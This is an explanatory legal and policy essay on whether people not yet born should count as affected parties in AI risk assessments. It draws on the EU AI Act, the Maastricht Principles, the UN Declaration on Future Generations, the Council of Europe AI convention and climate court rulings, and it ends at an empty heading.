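# Future generations as affected parties in AI risk assessment

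## Affected people and future generations in an AI risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is a structured review that describes the harm an artificial intelligence system could do and identifies the people it could harm. Developers and users of AI usually make one before the system goes into service. For most systems, all of those people are already alive. However, some researchers and AI companies think that very capable AI could contribute to human extinction, or to a political order that nobody could later undo. Such harms would affect people not yet born, or prevent their birth. There is little settled practice on whether or how an assessment should include these people.

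Suppose a retail chain wants to use a tool that ranks job applications. Its assessor knows quite well that a bad ranking could harm the applicants, who will each leave a name and a CV and can complain. Another assessor is looking at a frontier general-purpose model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, which customers can put to thousands of uses. Some of its effects will fall on those customers and the people around them. But if the model helped a small group take lasting control of a state, or helped cause a catastrophe that nobody survived, the effects would last beyond 2100. Most of the people affected would not exist at the time of the assessment.

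### The steps of an impact assessment

Mantelero (2024) points out in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that European Union law on digital technology does not distinguish between an "impact assessment" and a "risk assessment". He examines the version in the EU's AI Act, which looks at fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment, and divides it into three phases. The assessor first describes the system and its setting (scoping), then identifies possible harms and estimates their effect on rights (risk analysis), and finally chooses measures and checks that they work (risk management). For the two cases above, it helps to break these phases into five smaller steps.

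| Step | Hiring tool | Frontier general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | One employer and one purpose | Many customers and purposes, some of them still unknown |
| List the affected people | Job applicants | Customers, the people their actions reach, and possibly people born decades later |
| Name the rights or interests at stake | Equal treatment, privacy | For the gravest hazards, survival and the power of people to govern themselves |
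| Score the harm | Past applications show how often the tool ranks people wrongly | Severity may be extreme, and there are no past cases from which to estimate likelihood |
| Choose measures | Tests for bias, a human reviewer, a complaints channel | Safety tests, limits on access, delay or cancellation of the release |

Article 27 of the EU Act requires such an assessment only from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and those who use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover a retail chain that screens applicants for its own shops, although Mantelero offers his template for wider use. In his view, an assessor who lists rights and measures without giving evidence that the measures reduce the risk has only written a description, not an assessment. The assessor also has to revise the work when the system or its use changes.

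Mantelero distinguishes the moment when a risk becomes real from the moment when harm occurs. In his example, the atomic bomb was already a risk during the experiments, and the harm came when an air force dropped it. Assessment should happen at the earlier moment. With the hiring tool, the harm from a missed risk can often be repaired, since a rejected applicant can complain and the employer can look at the application again. Somebody born in 2100 has little to gain from complaining to a company that released a model in the 2020s, so for them nearly everything depends on what the assessor does beforehand.

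It is unclear which kind of review should consider future generations. Mantelero separates the assessment of a specific application from technology assessment, an older practice in which analysts study where a whole technology may lead, with special attention to indirect or delayed consequences. Neither suits a frontier model well, because it is a specific product whose gravest possible effects are indirect and delayed. Developers decide on release one model at a time, and a study of AI in general is not tied to any of those decisions. This is a reason to consider people born in 2100 in each model's assessment, although one could argue that they belong only in technology assessment.

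### Affected parties, rights-holders and duty-bearers

An affected party is a person or group that an assessment lists as someone an AI system could harm, whether or not they use it. For example, a job applicant is an affected party even if they have never seen the hiring tool. A duty-bearer is a state, company or person that owes someone a duty. The rights-holder is the one they owe it to, who is wronged if they breach it.

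A person can be an affected party without being a rights-holder. If a hiring tool marks an applicant down because of her sex, she is both, and the employer has wronged her. If the tool correctly ranks a better-qualified rival above her, she still loses the job and may be much worse off, but nobody has broken a duty to her. An assessor may want to record both losses, though only the first gives her a grievance against the employer as duty-bearer.

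The distinction matters in practice because some assessments cover only rights-holders. Companies have for years assessed the human rights impact of mines and other projects, and Mantelero describes these assessments as reviews of adverse effects on "potentially affected rights-holders". The list of people in the EU version likewise identifies both who is affected and which rights-holders are affected. Job applicants belong to both groups, but people not yet born may be affected without being rights-holders. In that case, an assessor who works strictly in terms of rights would have to leave them out, however badly they might fare.

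### Who belongs to future generations

Future generations are people who do not yet exist but will. International law has no authoritative definition, according to Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, but the main recent texts agree closely. *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), by Liebenberg, Khalfan and other human rights experts, defines them as generations that "do not yet exist but will exist". Governments adopted almost the same definition in the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). Deva (2024), in *Right to development of children and future generations*, his report as a UN special rapporteur, would extend the concept to all organisms. That goes well beyond the EU assessment, whose list covers only natural persons and groups.

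Basson and colleagues cite a UN estimate that more than 10 billion people will be born before the end of this century, most of them in countries that now have low or middle incomes. Nobody can say who these people will be. Basson and colleagues do not think this rules out duties towards them, because one can still specify a class, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180, and foresee that some present conduct would deny that class its basic rights.

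Assessors already work with classes of people rather than named individuals. When the retail chain reviews its hiring tool before first use, no one has applied yet, so the assessor writes "applicants". Article 27 likewise requires "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", and that wording sets no date by which the persons must be alive. The assessments of the hiring tool and the frontier model both cover people who cannot yet be named, but next month's applicants exist today and the residents of Mumbai in 2180 do not.

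The hiring tool can also affect future generations. Basson and colleagues stress that disadvantage passes from one generation to the next unless somebody acts to stop it, so a tool that kept a minority out of work for thirty years would affect children not yet conceived. That effect is slower than a catastrophe and much easier to reverse.

### Why children now alive form a separate group

Deva does not count children among "future generations", although the term often includes them in ordinary speech. He writes that they are "part of the present generation of rights holders" and should not be confused with people who do not yet exist. Treaties already protect children, especially the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every state has joined. Children can also take part in decisions. In a review of long-term risks, Liebenberg and colleagues would give their views special weight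 because children are closest in time to the people who will come next.

In *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts*, a study of climate lawsuits, Nolan makes the fullest argument for keeping children and future generations separate. She thinks merging them can harm both. If judges stretch children's rights to cover everyone yet to be born, those rights may become "future generations rights by other means", and living children may lose a body of law made for their own problems. Children's rights are also limited in scope, so they may serve future generations poorly. Most importantly, the two groups' interests can conflict. A government might cut programmes for today's children and justify the cut as a way to keep social security solvent for people not yet born. A judge who treats the two groups as one cannot describe that conflict, let alone settle it, and neither could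 a risk assessor.

Not everyone separates living children from future generations. The Global Campus of Human Rights includes children in "future generations" because they can use human rights law now, while people not yet born often cannot bring a case. Nolan reports that the young petitioners in a South Korean climate case also described themselves as "the future generation". This may be good strategy in court, but in an assessment it would hide people not yet born, whose place on the list of affected parties is in doubt. An assessor could write "future generations" and think only of today's schoolchildren.

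The lives of people alive at the time of an assessment will overlap with those of future generations. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100 and may live next door to a newborn. An AI system could harm them both, although only the older one existed and held rights when the assessor did the work. There is no natural gap between the two groups, and the line between them moves with every birth. The assessor still has to draw it somewhere, and can at least apply a test of whether someone was born before or after the date of the assessment.

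### Extinction and lock-in

Extinction risk is the chance that an event ends the human species. An event can do this without killing everybody at once, if the survivors are too few, or too badly off, for humanity to continue.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that later people cannot change for a very long time. For example, a government might use AI to watch every opponent and to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation earlier dictators needed. AI systems might also run schools and courts for centuries on values their makers chose. Life under lock-in might be miserable or quite comfortable, but in either case the people living under it could not change it. There is no exact threshold for "very long", but a constitution that is hard to amend, or a ruler who will eventually die, does not qualify as lock-in.

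Extinction kills everyone alive when it happens, who are clearly its victims, and prevents later generations from existing. Lock-in leaves future people alive, perhaps in their billions, under conditions they cannot change. An assessor can therefore point to future people who would suffer under lock-in and compare their lives with freer ones, but cannot do the same for people who would never exist because of extinction.

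Extinction risks complicate the definition of future generations. Read strictly, the phrase "will exist" leaves out anyone whose birth an extinction would prevent. Nolan discusses a milder version of the problem, in which present environmental decisions mean that some possible people never exist. She still counts them as future generations because it is still possible to ensure their existence. An assessor working before an extinction is in a similar position, since it is only a risk and the people may yet be born.

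### Three possible answers

Whether future people belong among the affected parties can be answered in three ways.

On the strongest view, future generations have rights, so present states and companies owe them duties, and a reckless developer would wrong them just as a biased employer wrongs a job applicant. Liebenberg and colleagues hold this view and describe future generations as "legally entitled to human rights". An assessor who shares it lists people born in 2100 as affected parties and names the rights the system puts at risk.

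A middle view is that future people have interests that create duties for the living but do not give anyone a right. In the Declaration, the governments of the United Nations repeatedly promise to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024), which brings together the heads of UN agencies, observes that people commonly express duties to the future as responsibilities of the present. Nolan recounts that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its 2021 climate ruling, found that the constitution makes lawmakers responsible for future generations, but that neither unborn persons nor future generations hold fundamental rights they could invoke as their own. On this view, an assessor would list future people as affected parties and record their interests, but would not attribute rights to them.

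The narrowest view is that an assessment needs to count only people who are alive now. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position on legal obligations in a 2024 Swiss climate case, holding that obligations under the European Convention extend only to individuals "currently alive". This was consistent with earlier legal opinion. A 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council stated that human rights law "does not attempt to define the rights of future generations". The court's ruling concerns only one treaty, and a person can accept it and still think that future people matter morally. An assessor who counts only the living can still consider harms in 2100, because many of today's children will be alive then, but would leave out anything that happens after the last of them has died.

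Lock-in and extinction may differ in whether they violate the rights of future people. Someone may believe that people living under a lock-in in 2100 will have rights, and that whoever caused the lock-in will have violated them. The same person may deny that extinction violates the rights of the people it prevents from existing, because people who never exist have no rights.

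## Deciding whether future generations hold rights or only interests under international texts

Two recent international texts on future generations differ on whether people not yet born have rights. The Maastricht Principles of February 2023, written by a group of human rights experts, state that they do. In the Declaration on Future Generations of September 2024, governments promised to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations but did not call them rights-holders. Both texts are soft law, meaning they guide the reading of law without binding states as a treaty does. Neither is mainly about AI, so an assessor has to work out how much of each applies to an AI system.

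### Who wrote the Maastricht Principles

Sandra Liebenberg, a professor of human rights law at Stellenbosch University, chaired the seven-person group that drafted the Principles. According to Liebenberg and colleagues, the work took nearly six years and involved academics, current and former holders of human rights posts, civil society organisations, social movements and members of Indigenous Peoples. The group adopted the text in Maastricht on 3 February 2023.

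Fifty-eight people endorsed the Principles, including Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and several members of the committees that monitor UN human rights treaties. They all signed in a personal capacity, according to a note at the end of the list, so a UN special rapporteur's signature does not commit the UN. No state, court or UN body adopted the Principles. Aoife Nolan and Surya Deva also signed. An assessor who cites Deva's UN report alongside the Principles is therefore partly citing the same person twice.

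Experts have produced texts like this before, including the Limburg Principles of 1986 on economic and social rights. The Statute of the International Court of Justice allows judges to use the writings of leading scholars as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law. An expert text has roughly that weight. It may persuade a judge interpreting a treaty, but it cannot create an obligation that states have not accepted.

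Liebenberg and colleagues also aimed both to clarify existing law and to offer a "progressive interpretation and development" of it, but they do not mark which principles do which. For example, they write that states "must" respect the rights of living children, which is settled treaty law, and that states "must" protect future generations from the conduct of companies, which depends much more on interpretation. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the word "must" whether a duty already exists.

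Some UN officials have accepted the experts' view. In the UN Chief Executives Board's *Duties to the future through an intergenerational equity lens* (2024), a working group from 19 UN bodies calls future generations "both rights-holders and duty-bearers". They become duty-bearers because they will owe the same care to the people who come after them. The working group cites the Maastricht Principles, but writes that it does not aim to give "definitive positions" and that the rights of future generations need "greater clarity". It wrote the document for UN staff, eight months before governments agreed on different language.

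### The legal case for rights

Under Principle 1, future generations "will exist" and "will inherit the Earth", and they include groups and peoples as well as individual persons. Including peoples matters because some rights, such as self-determination, belong to a people as a whole.

In Principle 2, Liebenberg and colleagues give three legal bases for the claim that future generations have rights. The first is that international law recognises human rights for all people and does not limit them to present generations. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights contains no time limit. But the lack of a limit is weak evidence, because the governments that adopted the Declaration in 1948 may not have thought about people born in 2100. The European Court of Human Rights has since read its own convention as covering only the living.

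The second basis is the large body of international law in which states accept responsibilities towards future generations or try to be fair between generations, including the 1972 convention on world heritage and the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. These responsibilities do not necessarily give future generations rights. A museum, for example, has a responsibility to look after its paintings but does not owe this to the paintings. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted the responsibility without the right in its climate ruling. The legal analysis *Back to the Future?* also notes that treaties mostly mention future generations in their preambles or in aspirational language. Judges may use a preamble to interpret a treaty, but it is not binding by itself.

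The third basis is general principles of law, which Liebenberg and colleagues draw from sources around the world, including national constitutions, Indigenous legal traditions and the major religions. These sources make the evidence much broader and less Western. However, much of it again concerns "obligations and responsibilities", so the same gap between obligations and rights remains.

Together, the three bases make a good case that present people have duties concerning future people, and a more contestable one that future people hold matching rights. The duties alone may be enough to include future people in the list of affected parties, because an assessor can list someone who is not a rights-holder.

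### AI in the Maastricht Principles

Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties into three: to respect rights by not violating them, to protect them against violations by others, and to fulfil them by taking positive steps. Liebenberg and colleagues use the same division, and provisions relevant to AI appear under each duty.

Principle 17 lists ways a state can fail to respect the rights of future generations. These include building or using AI systems that "threaten the full enjoyment" of those rights (17(m)) and developing or using surveillance technologies "or other means of social control" that would infringe them (17(l)). A government that makes itself impossible to remove by watching every opponent would fall under both. Principle 16 sets the general threshold by requiring a state to avoid conduct that it foresees, or ought reasonably to foresee, will create or contribute to a substantial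 risk of violations.

Principle 17 covers states' own conduct, but frontier models usually come from companies, so the duty to protect is more relevant. Under Principle 19(f), a state breaches that duty if it fails to properly regulate, or where appropriate ban, research and other activities that carry a "reasonably foreseeable and substantial risk" to future generations' rights. The examples given are genetic engineering and geo-engineering. AI is not mentioned, but the list is not exhaustive, and research on very capable AI could fit.

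The meaning of "substantial" is less clear. Suppose a developer's own staff estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that a line of research leads to human extinction. The probability is small but the harm is enormous, and Principle 19(f) does not specify which matters. An assessor would have to argue the point, perhaps by citing Principle 9, which calls for strong precaution where harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life would be irreparable.

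Under Principle 20(c)(iv), the provision closest to the assessor's work, states should require public bodies and private actors to carry out environmental and human rights impact assessments, "explicitly including impacts on the rights of future generations". If a country turned this into law, a developer would have to consider people born in 2100 before releasing a model. Until then, the provision is a recommendation to lawmakers, and a developer does not break the law by ignoring it.

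Under Principle 25, companies should make a policy commitment to respect the human rights of future generations and carry out due diligence, which means looking for actual and potential harms from their activities, products and business relationships. They should then disclose what they find and prevent, reduce or remedy the harm. A retail chain would have to examine a hiring tool it bought from another company, and a developer of a frontier model would have to examine what its customers do with the model. The duty covers ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones. For example, it would cover the harm from a hiring tool that keeps one minority poor for decades, if the company could trace the effect that far.

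The timing in Principle 31 also suits an assessment. A state is responsible from the moment it fails to act as it should, so no one has to wait until 2100 to identify a breach. Someone would still have to bring the case, and Principle 30 asks states to let the victims' representatives do so.

### How the drafters explain the AI provision

The seven drafters and a new co-author, Gideon Basson, published their commentary in 2025 as an article of about 250 pages in *Human Rights Quarterly*. It covers developments up to the end of September 2024. Because nearly the same people wrote both documents, the commentary is good evidence of what the drafters meant, but not an independent check on whether they are right about the law.

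In explaining Principle 17(m), Basson and colleagues write that certain forms of AI development may pose "serious threats to human existence and Earth ecosystems", and that people may not yet fully appreciate the nature and extent of these threats. They do not say which forms they mean or how the harm would happen, and they cite no source for the sentence. An assessor can use the passage to show that the drafters thought 17(m) covered risks of this kind, but not to estimate how likely the harm is.

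The explanation of 17(m) does not discuss loss of control over AI. The closest passage is in the explanation of 17(l), which quotes a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights calling for AI and robotics to remain under "meaningful human control". Neither explanation mentions lock-in by name. The explanations do warn that surveillance can discourage people from assembling peacefully, and a population that cannot protest will find it harder to change its government. But they describe this as a danger of unregulated technology in general and do not consider a regime that nobody could ever remove.

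Most of the harms that Basson and colleagues list are more familiar, such as unemployment, segregation in the labour market, discrimination by algorithms, disinformation and heavy use of resources. Much of this comes from a UN committee on economic and social rights and from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. They quote an expert survey from that report that found concern about AI harms "over the coming year", a very short horizon for a text about future generations.

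The advisory body's idea of starting with who is most exposed to AI risks may still be useful. The body considered a complete list of those risks a "fool's errand". It also wanted governments to make sure that AI risks are not passed on to future generations, as has happened with climate change. An assessor who starts from exposure has some reason to list future people early, since they cannot refuse a system, complain about it or vote against the people who allowed it.

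### Does the Council of Europe's AI convention cover future generations?

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024) is a treaty that binds its parties. Article 16(1) requires them to have measures that identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems and take account of "actual and potential impacts" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

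Basson and colleagues argue that the convention covers the rights of future generations, although it does not explicitly mention them. Its duties apply to activities throughout the lifecycle of an AI system, and many systems will still be running years from now. In their view, this "necessarily implies" a duty to assess and prevent reasonably foreseeable effects on the human rights of future generations.

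The argument works well over a decade or two. If a government agency starts using an AI system to decide benefit claims in 2026 and still uses it in 2046, some claimants will be 18-year-olds who were not born when it started. They will hold rights like anybody else, so one can think the agency should have considered them without believing that unborn people have rights.

The treaty's reference to a lifecycle works less well for the gravest hazards. A developer may withdraw a frontier model after a few years, but if the model had helped a small group take lasting control of a state, the effects would continue long after the model's lifecycle ended. The reference determines which activities the treaty covers, not how far into the future an assessor should look for their consequences.

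The phrase "potential impacts" offers better support, because it has no end date. If somebody is imprisoned in 2100 for criticising a regime that AI put in place, that is an impact on human rights even if the original model is no longer running. But this is another argument from silence, and a government could reply that it agreed to protect only people who are alive. The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the same organisation, took that position on the older European Convention. Its ruling does not decide the meaning of the AI treaty, but it makes "necessarily" too strong. It is safer to say that the AI treaty can be read to include future generations.

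Article 16(1) also mentions democracy and the rule of law. An assessor who thinks a system could permanently weaken elections or courts can record that risk under the treaty without deciding whether people born in 2100 hold rights. This may be the simpler route for lock-in, but it does not help much with extinction, because no later democracy would exist to be damaged. The treaty addresses governments, so it would affect developers mainly through national law.

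### What governments promised in the UN Declaration

Governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Unlike the Maastricht Principles, it records what governments were willing to agree to, but it is still soft law and gives nobody a claim in court.

The United Nations text uses the phrase "needs and interests" eleven times. It also uses the word "rights", but never names future generations as the holders. The second guiding principle calls for respect for human rights "for all", without "distinction or discrimination of any kind". Someone who agrees with Liebenberg and colleagues could argue that "all" includes people born in 2100, a reading the governments neither stated nor ruled out.

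The Declaration on Future Generations, an annex to the Pact for the Future, does not mention AI. Its closest passage is a commitment to use the benefits of "existing, new and emerging technologies" and reduce the associated risks through effective governance, which is general enough to include AI, nuclear power and gene editing. Governments did write about AI in the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's other annex, where they recognised an urgent need to assess AI's effects on the "well-being and rights of individuals". An assessor can reasonably read the two annexes together.

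The third action matters most for impact assessment. Governments undertook to promote "forward-looking, evidence-based impact assessments" and to develop "stronger anticipatory risk analyses". They probably had public policy in mind rather than product releases, because the sentence is about national and global accounting systems and goes on to measures of progress beyond gross domestic product. They set no method or date. The word "evidence-based" could also cause trouble for an assessor of extinction risk, who has no past extinctions to study, but the reference to anticipatory analysis suggests that governments did not want to consider only harms that have already happened.

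### How rights language disappeared from the drafts

An earlier draft of the Declaration on Future Generations gave future generations rights. The United Nations released four versions for negotiation between March and August 2024: the *Zero Draft*, *REV1*, *REV2* and *REV3*.

| Version | Prosperity and sustainable development | Health | Partnerships with civil society, scientists and companies |
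|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 March | "The rights of future generations to thrive" | "the rights of future generations to the highest standard of health" | "needs, interests and rights" |
| First revision, 31 May | "The ability of future generations to thrive" | Future generations "will enjoy the same right" to health | "needs and interests" |
| Second revision, 2 July | "The opportunity for future generations to thrive" | "the right of future generations" to health | "needs and interests" |
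| Third revision, 13 August | As in the second revision | A right to health, with no mention of who holds it | "needs and interests" |
| Adopted text, 22 September | As in the second revision | As in the third revision | "needs and interests" |

The first revision removed two of the three references, and the third revision removed the right to health. The verbs also became weaker. The zero draft used the standard human rights law formula, under which states were to "respect, protect and fulfill" the needs, interests and rights of future generations. By the second revision, states were only to "safeguard" needs and interests.

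The wording on technology changed in similar ways. Early versions called for "safe, secure" and "trustworthy" technology and referred to the Global Digital Compact, which would have linked the Declaration to AI governance. The third revision replaced both with "responsible and ethical use" of technology. It also added the aim of "a safer world without nuclear weapons", a rare reference to a technology that could cause destruction on a global scale, but the adopted text omits this aim.

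The permanent representatives of Jamaica and the Netherlands co-facilitated the negotiations. IISD (2024), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that they drew on a compilation document and released the first revision after delegations had discussed the zero draft in May. Some governments therefore probably objected to the references to rights, but this account does not identify them, and neither it nor the drafts explain why they objected.

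The best available account of the negotiations is in *Back to the Future?*. Some authoritarian governments, supported by the Group of 77 (a coalition of 134 developing countries), wanted to emphasise sustainable development instead of human rights. Several Western countries, especially in the European Union, wanted stronger human rights language. This account is second-hand and concerns human rights in general, so it is not a sound basis for attributing a view on unborn people to any particular country.

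The deletions probably reflect, in part, the wider dispute over human rights language, not just objections to rights for future generations. *Broken Silence* (2024), a blog post that compares the later drafts, records that the third revision replaced the "promotion, protection and fulfillment of human rights" with a milder phrase about respect for them. That passage concerned everyone, including people now alive.

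Delegations struggled to agree even on the milder text. The United Nations co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a draft passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. They reported in a letter of 9 September that "some delegations and one group" had objected to several paragraphs, and they presented another revision two weeks before the summit.

The deletions still count against the Maastricht Principles' view that international law already gives future generations rights. If governments had shared that view, the zero draft would only have restated the law, and they would have had less reason to remove the references. But governments sometimes refuse to repeat rules they accept, for example because they fear new claims for money. The drafting history shows that they could not agree to affirm such rights, not that they agreed to deny them.

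Opinions differ on whether the loss of rights language matters. At an event reported in Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*, Deva called the draft "problematic, because it does not use the language of rights". *Back to the Future?* also calls the outcome regrettable, but finds it consistent with current international law and recent court decisions. It cites the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys, who argues for keeping the focus on people alive today.

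The United Nations Secretary-General's policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations*, also offered a compromise. It describes how present actions already influence future people's "eventual ability to effectively enjoy all human rights". On this view, people born in 2100 will have rights once they exist, and the living should avoid making those rights worthless in advance, so nobody has to settle whether the rights exist today. The first revision's reference to the "ability" of future generations to thrive is similar, although it no longer mentions human rights.

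### What has followed the Declaration

Some governments have started to apply the Declaration. A year after it was adopted, the School of International Futures (SOIF) reported in *One Year in Practice* that the Netherlands was using a "Generation Test" to apply fairness between generations consistently across its policymaking. SOIF presents the test as a success, but it advocates for the Declaration and may be inclined to see progress. It was also working with a Group of Friends for Future Generations at the UN and still hoping that the Secretary-General would appoint a special envoy.

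In 2025, the UN missions of Kenya, Jamaica and the Netherlands took part in a series of meetings on implementing the Declaration on Future Generations (DFG). SOIF's *The DFG and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) records one of these meetings, which dealt with the UN's development goals. These steps concern public policy and place no duty on a company that releases an AI model.

Governments decided to review the Declaration at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 83rd session, which begins in September 2028, and asked the Secretary-General to report on progress. They could use that meeting to say whether forward-looking impact assessments should cover AI, but the Declaration does not require them to.

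### What an assessor can cite each text for

An assessor can cite the Maastricht Principles for the view that future generations hold human rights, and for a detailed proposal of what those rights would require of states and companies. The assessment should say whose view this is. It can accurately state that fifty-eight human rights experts endorsed the position that people not yet born are rights-holders, but the Principles alone do not support the claim that international law gives people born in 2100 a right to be free from harmful AI. A company may also adopt Principle 25 as its own policy, and its assessor can then hold it to that standard whatever the law requires.

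The commentary helps interpret the Principles and shows that the drafters considered AI a possible threat to human existence. An assessor needs technical evidence from elsewhere to show that the threat is real. The UN working group's answers show that some officials, though not necessarily governments, describe future generations as rights-holders.

The Declaration is the better authority for the claim that future people count at all. Governments agreed that people who do not yet exist have needs and interests, accepted a responsibility to safeguard them, and promised to promote impact assessments that look ahead. An assessor can cite it to justify listing people born in 2100 as affected parties, but it does not set a rule about AI, impose a duty on developers, or prove that future generations have no rights.

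The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty of the three. An assessor for a government that has joined it can cite Article 16(1) for the duty to assess AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessor should present the extension of this duty to future generations as Basson and colleagues' interpretation and note that the treaty does not mention future generations.

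## Finding who can sue or speak for people not yet born

People not yet born cannot go to court, so somebody alive has to sue for them or bring a case that happens to protect them too. Whether judges will hear the case depends on standing, the right to bring a claim in court. Outside the courts, a living person or office can act as a proxy, speaking for future generations while others make a decision. Someone assessing AI risk is more likely to need a proxy than a lawyer, but court rulings are the best evidence of what legal status the proxy can claim for future people.

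### Six rulings on future generations

The main rulings concern forests and climate change, not AI. The earliest is the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Oposa vs. Factoran* (1993). Colombia's Supreme Court ruled on the Amazon in 2018, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issued its climate order, known as *Neubauer*, in 2021. The European Court of Human Rights decided *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* in 2024. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights each published an advisory opinion, which explains the law without deciding a dispute.

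| Ruling | Do unborn people hold rights? | Is there a duty concerning them? | Who brought the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1993 | Implied, but not explained | Yes, each generation has a responsibility to the next | Children and their parents, also on behalf of later generations |
| Colombia, 2018 | Apparently yes | Yes | 25 children and young people |
| Germany, 2021 | No, not yet | Yes, a duty without a matching right | Living individuals; the court turned environmental associations away |
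| European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | No, state obligations under the European Convention cover people now alive | Not under the Convention, though states accepted one in a climate treaty | An association of older women; four individual women failed |
| International Court of Justice, 2025 | Left open | States should give "due regard" to their interests | Nobody; the UN General Assembly asked for the opinion |
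| Inter-American Court, 2025 | As a collective interest | Yes | Nobody; Chile and Colombia asked for the opinion |

### Children who sued for later generations

In the Philippine case, a group of children and their parents asked the courts to cancel every logging licence in the country. They alleged that the rainforest had shrunk from about 16 million hectares in the mid-1960s to 1.2 million in 1987, while existing licences covered 3.89 million. A trial judge dismissed the case because, in his view, the children had not identified a specific legal right, logging policy was a matter for politicians, and cancelling the licences would break contracts. The Supreme Court rejected all three grounds. It had "no difficulty" in ruling that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for succeeding generations.

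The judges started from the Philippine constitution, which protects a right to a "balanced and healthful ecology", and added that every generation has a responsibility to preserve that ecology for the next. A child who defends her own right therefore also fulfils her duty to later generations. The judges wrote that the right belonged to the children "and all those they represent", which seems to include people not yet born, but they did not explain how anyone can hold a right before birth. They hardly needed to, because the living children held the same right, faced the same loss, and could probably have sued for themselves alone.

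The court decided less than the ruling's fame suggests. It reinstated the case without determining whether logging would harm later generations, because judges assume the claimant's facts are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case at the start. It allowed the children to add the licence holders as defendants but cancelled no licences. Justice Feliciano agreed with the result but thought the right they claimed was extremely broad, and wanted them to rely on a "specific, operable legal right". A lawsuit based on a general right to be safe from AI would face the same criticism.

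In Colombia, 25 children and young people sued the president, two ministries and local governments over deforestation in the Amazon. According to a translated extract in ELAW's *Sentencia 4360-2018 de la Corte Suprema de Justicia, Sala de Casacion Civil*, the judges extended legal protection to "those subjects not yet born", who deserve the environmental conditions that people enjoy today. They also declared the Amazon a subject of rights. InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, summarises the ruling as finding that future generations "have rights protections". ESCR-Net, a human rights network, goes further in *STC 4360-2018*, reporting that future generations "can bring suit". That cannot be literally true, since all 25 claimants were alive. The ruling is still the clearest support from a national court for the view that unborn people have rights.

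### A German duty without a right

Complainants, some of whom lived in Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged a German law that set how much greenhouse gas the country could emit until 2030. The Federal Constitutional Court held that future generations do not yet have fundamental rights, but that the state's duty to protect life and health can extend to them, especially "where irreversible processes are at stake". The court called this duty "objective", meaning it binds the state but gives nobody a personal right to enforce it. Two environmental associations also tried to enforce the constitution's environmental clause as "advocates of nature", but the court found that German law did not allow this.

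The complainants living in Germany won on the basis of their own freedom. If Germany used up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030, it would have to restrict travel, manufacturing and much else far more severely afterwards, and they would live under those restrictions. The court let them sue in advance because the process would be irreversible and a complaint might be futile by the time the restrictions arrived. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use this argument because German restrictions would never apply to them.

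Hartwig (2024) describes the order as a verdict "defending the rights of future generations". That fairly describes its effect, but the legal basis was the protection of living people. People born later benefit because they share the same interest. This basis would not protect them from a harm that begins after today's complainants have died.

The argument about freedom could still be useful against lock-in. Suppose a government planned to give an AI system irrevocable control of its police and courts. A 20-year-old could argue, without mentioning anyone unborn, that the decision already determines how free she will be at 60, and that by then no court could help her. Her chances are hard to judge, because the German court found a violation only after establishing in detail how emissions before 2030 would reduce freedom afterwards.

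### Associations at the European Court of Human Rights

KlimaSeniorinnen is a Swiss association of older women, who are more likely than most people to die in heatwaves. The association and four individual women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court limited states' obligations to people now alive, but it noted that future generations will bear a growing burden and have no part in current decisions, so governments may favour short-term interests at their expense. The court thought this risk strengthened the case for letting judges review climate policy. An assessor could use the same reasoning to justify closer scrutiny of an AI system whose harms would fall on people who can't take part in decisions about it, whether or not those people have rights.

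The European Court of Human Rights excludes lawsuits brought simply on behalf of the public, so an individual had to show that climate change exposed her to especially serious harm and that she had a pressing need for protection. The four women did not qualify as victims, according to the court's *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*. The association succeeded under a different test, which requires an organisation to be lawfully established, to have the purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and to be genuinely qualified to represent them. By sixteen votes to one, the judges found a violation of the right to private and family life, and they unanimously found a violation of the right of access to a court, according to the court's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

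An association for people born in 2100 would probably fail this test, because an association must represent affected individuals within the state's jurisdiction, and the court had already limited the state's obligations to the living. The University of Auckland commentary *What does the European Court of Human Rights’ KlimaSeniorinnen judgment mean for future generations?* is more hopeful, and counts the judgment among a growing number in which courts have read fairness between generations into established law. Both readings can be right, because a court can consider future generations when deciding how much a state owes the living without deciding that the state owes anything to the unborn.

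### The advisory opinions of 2025

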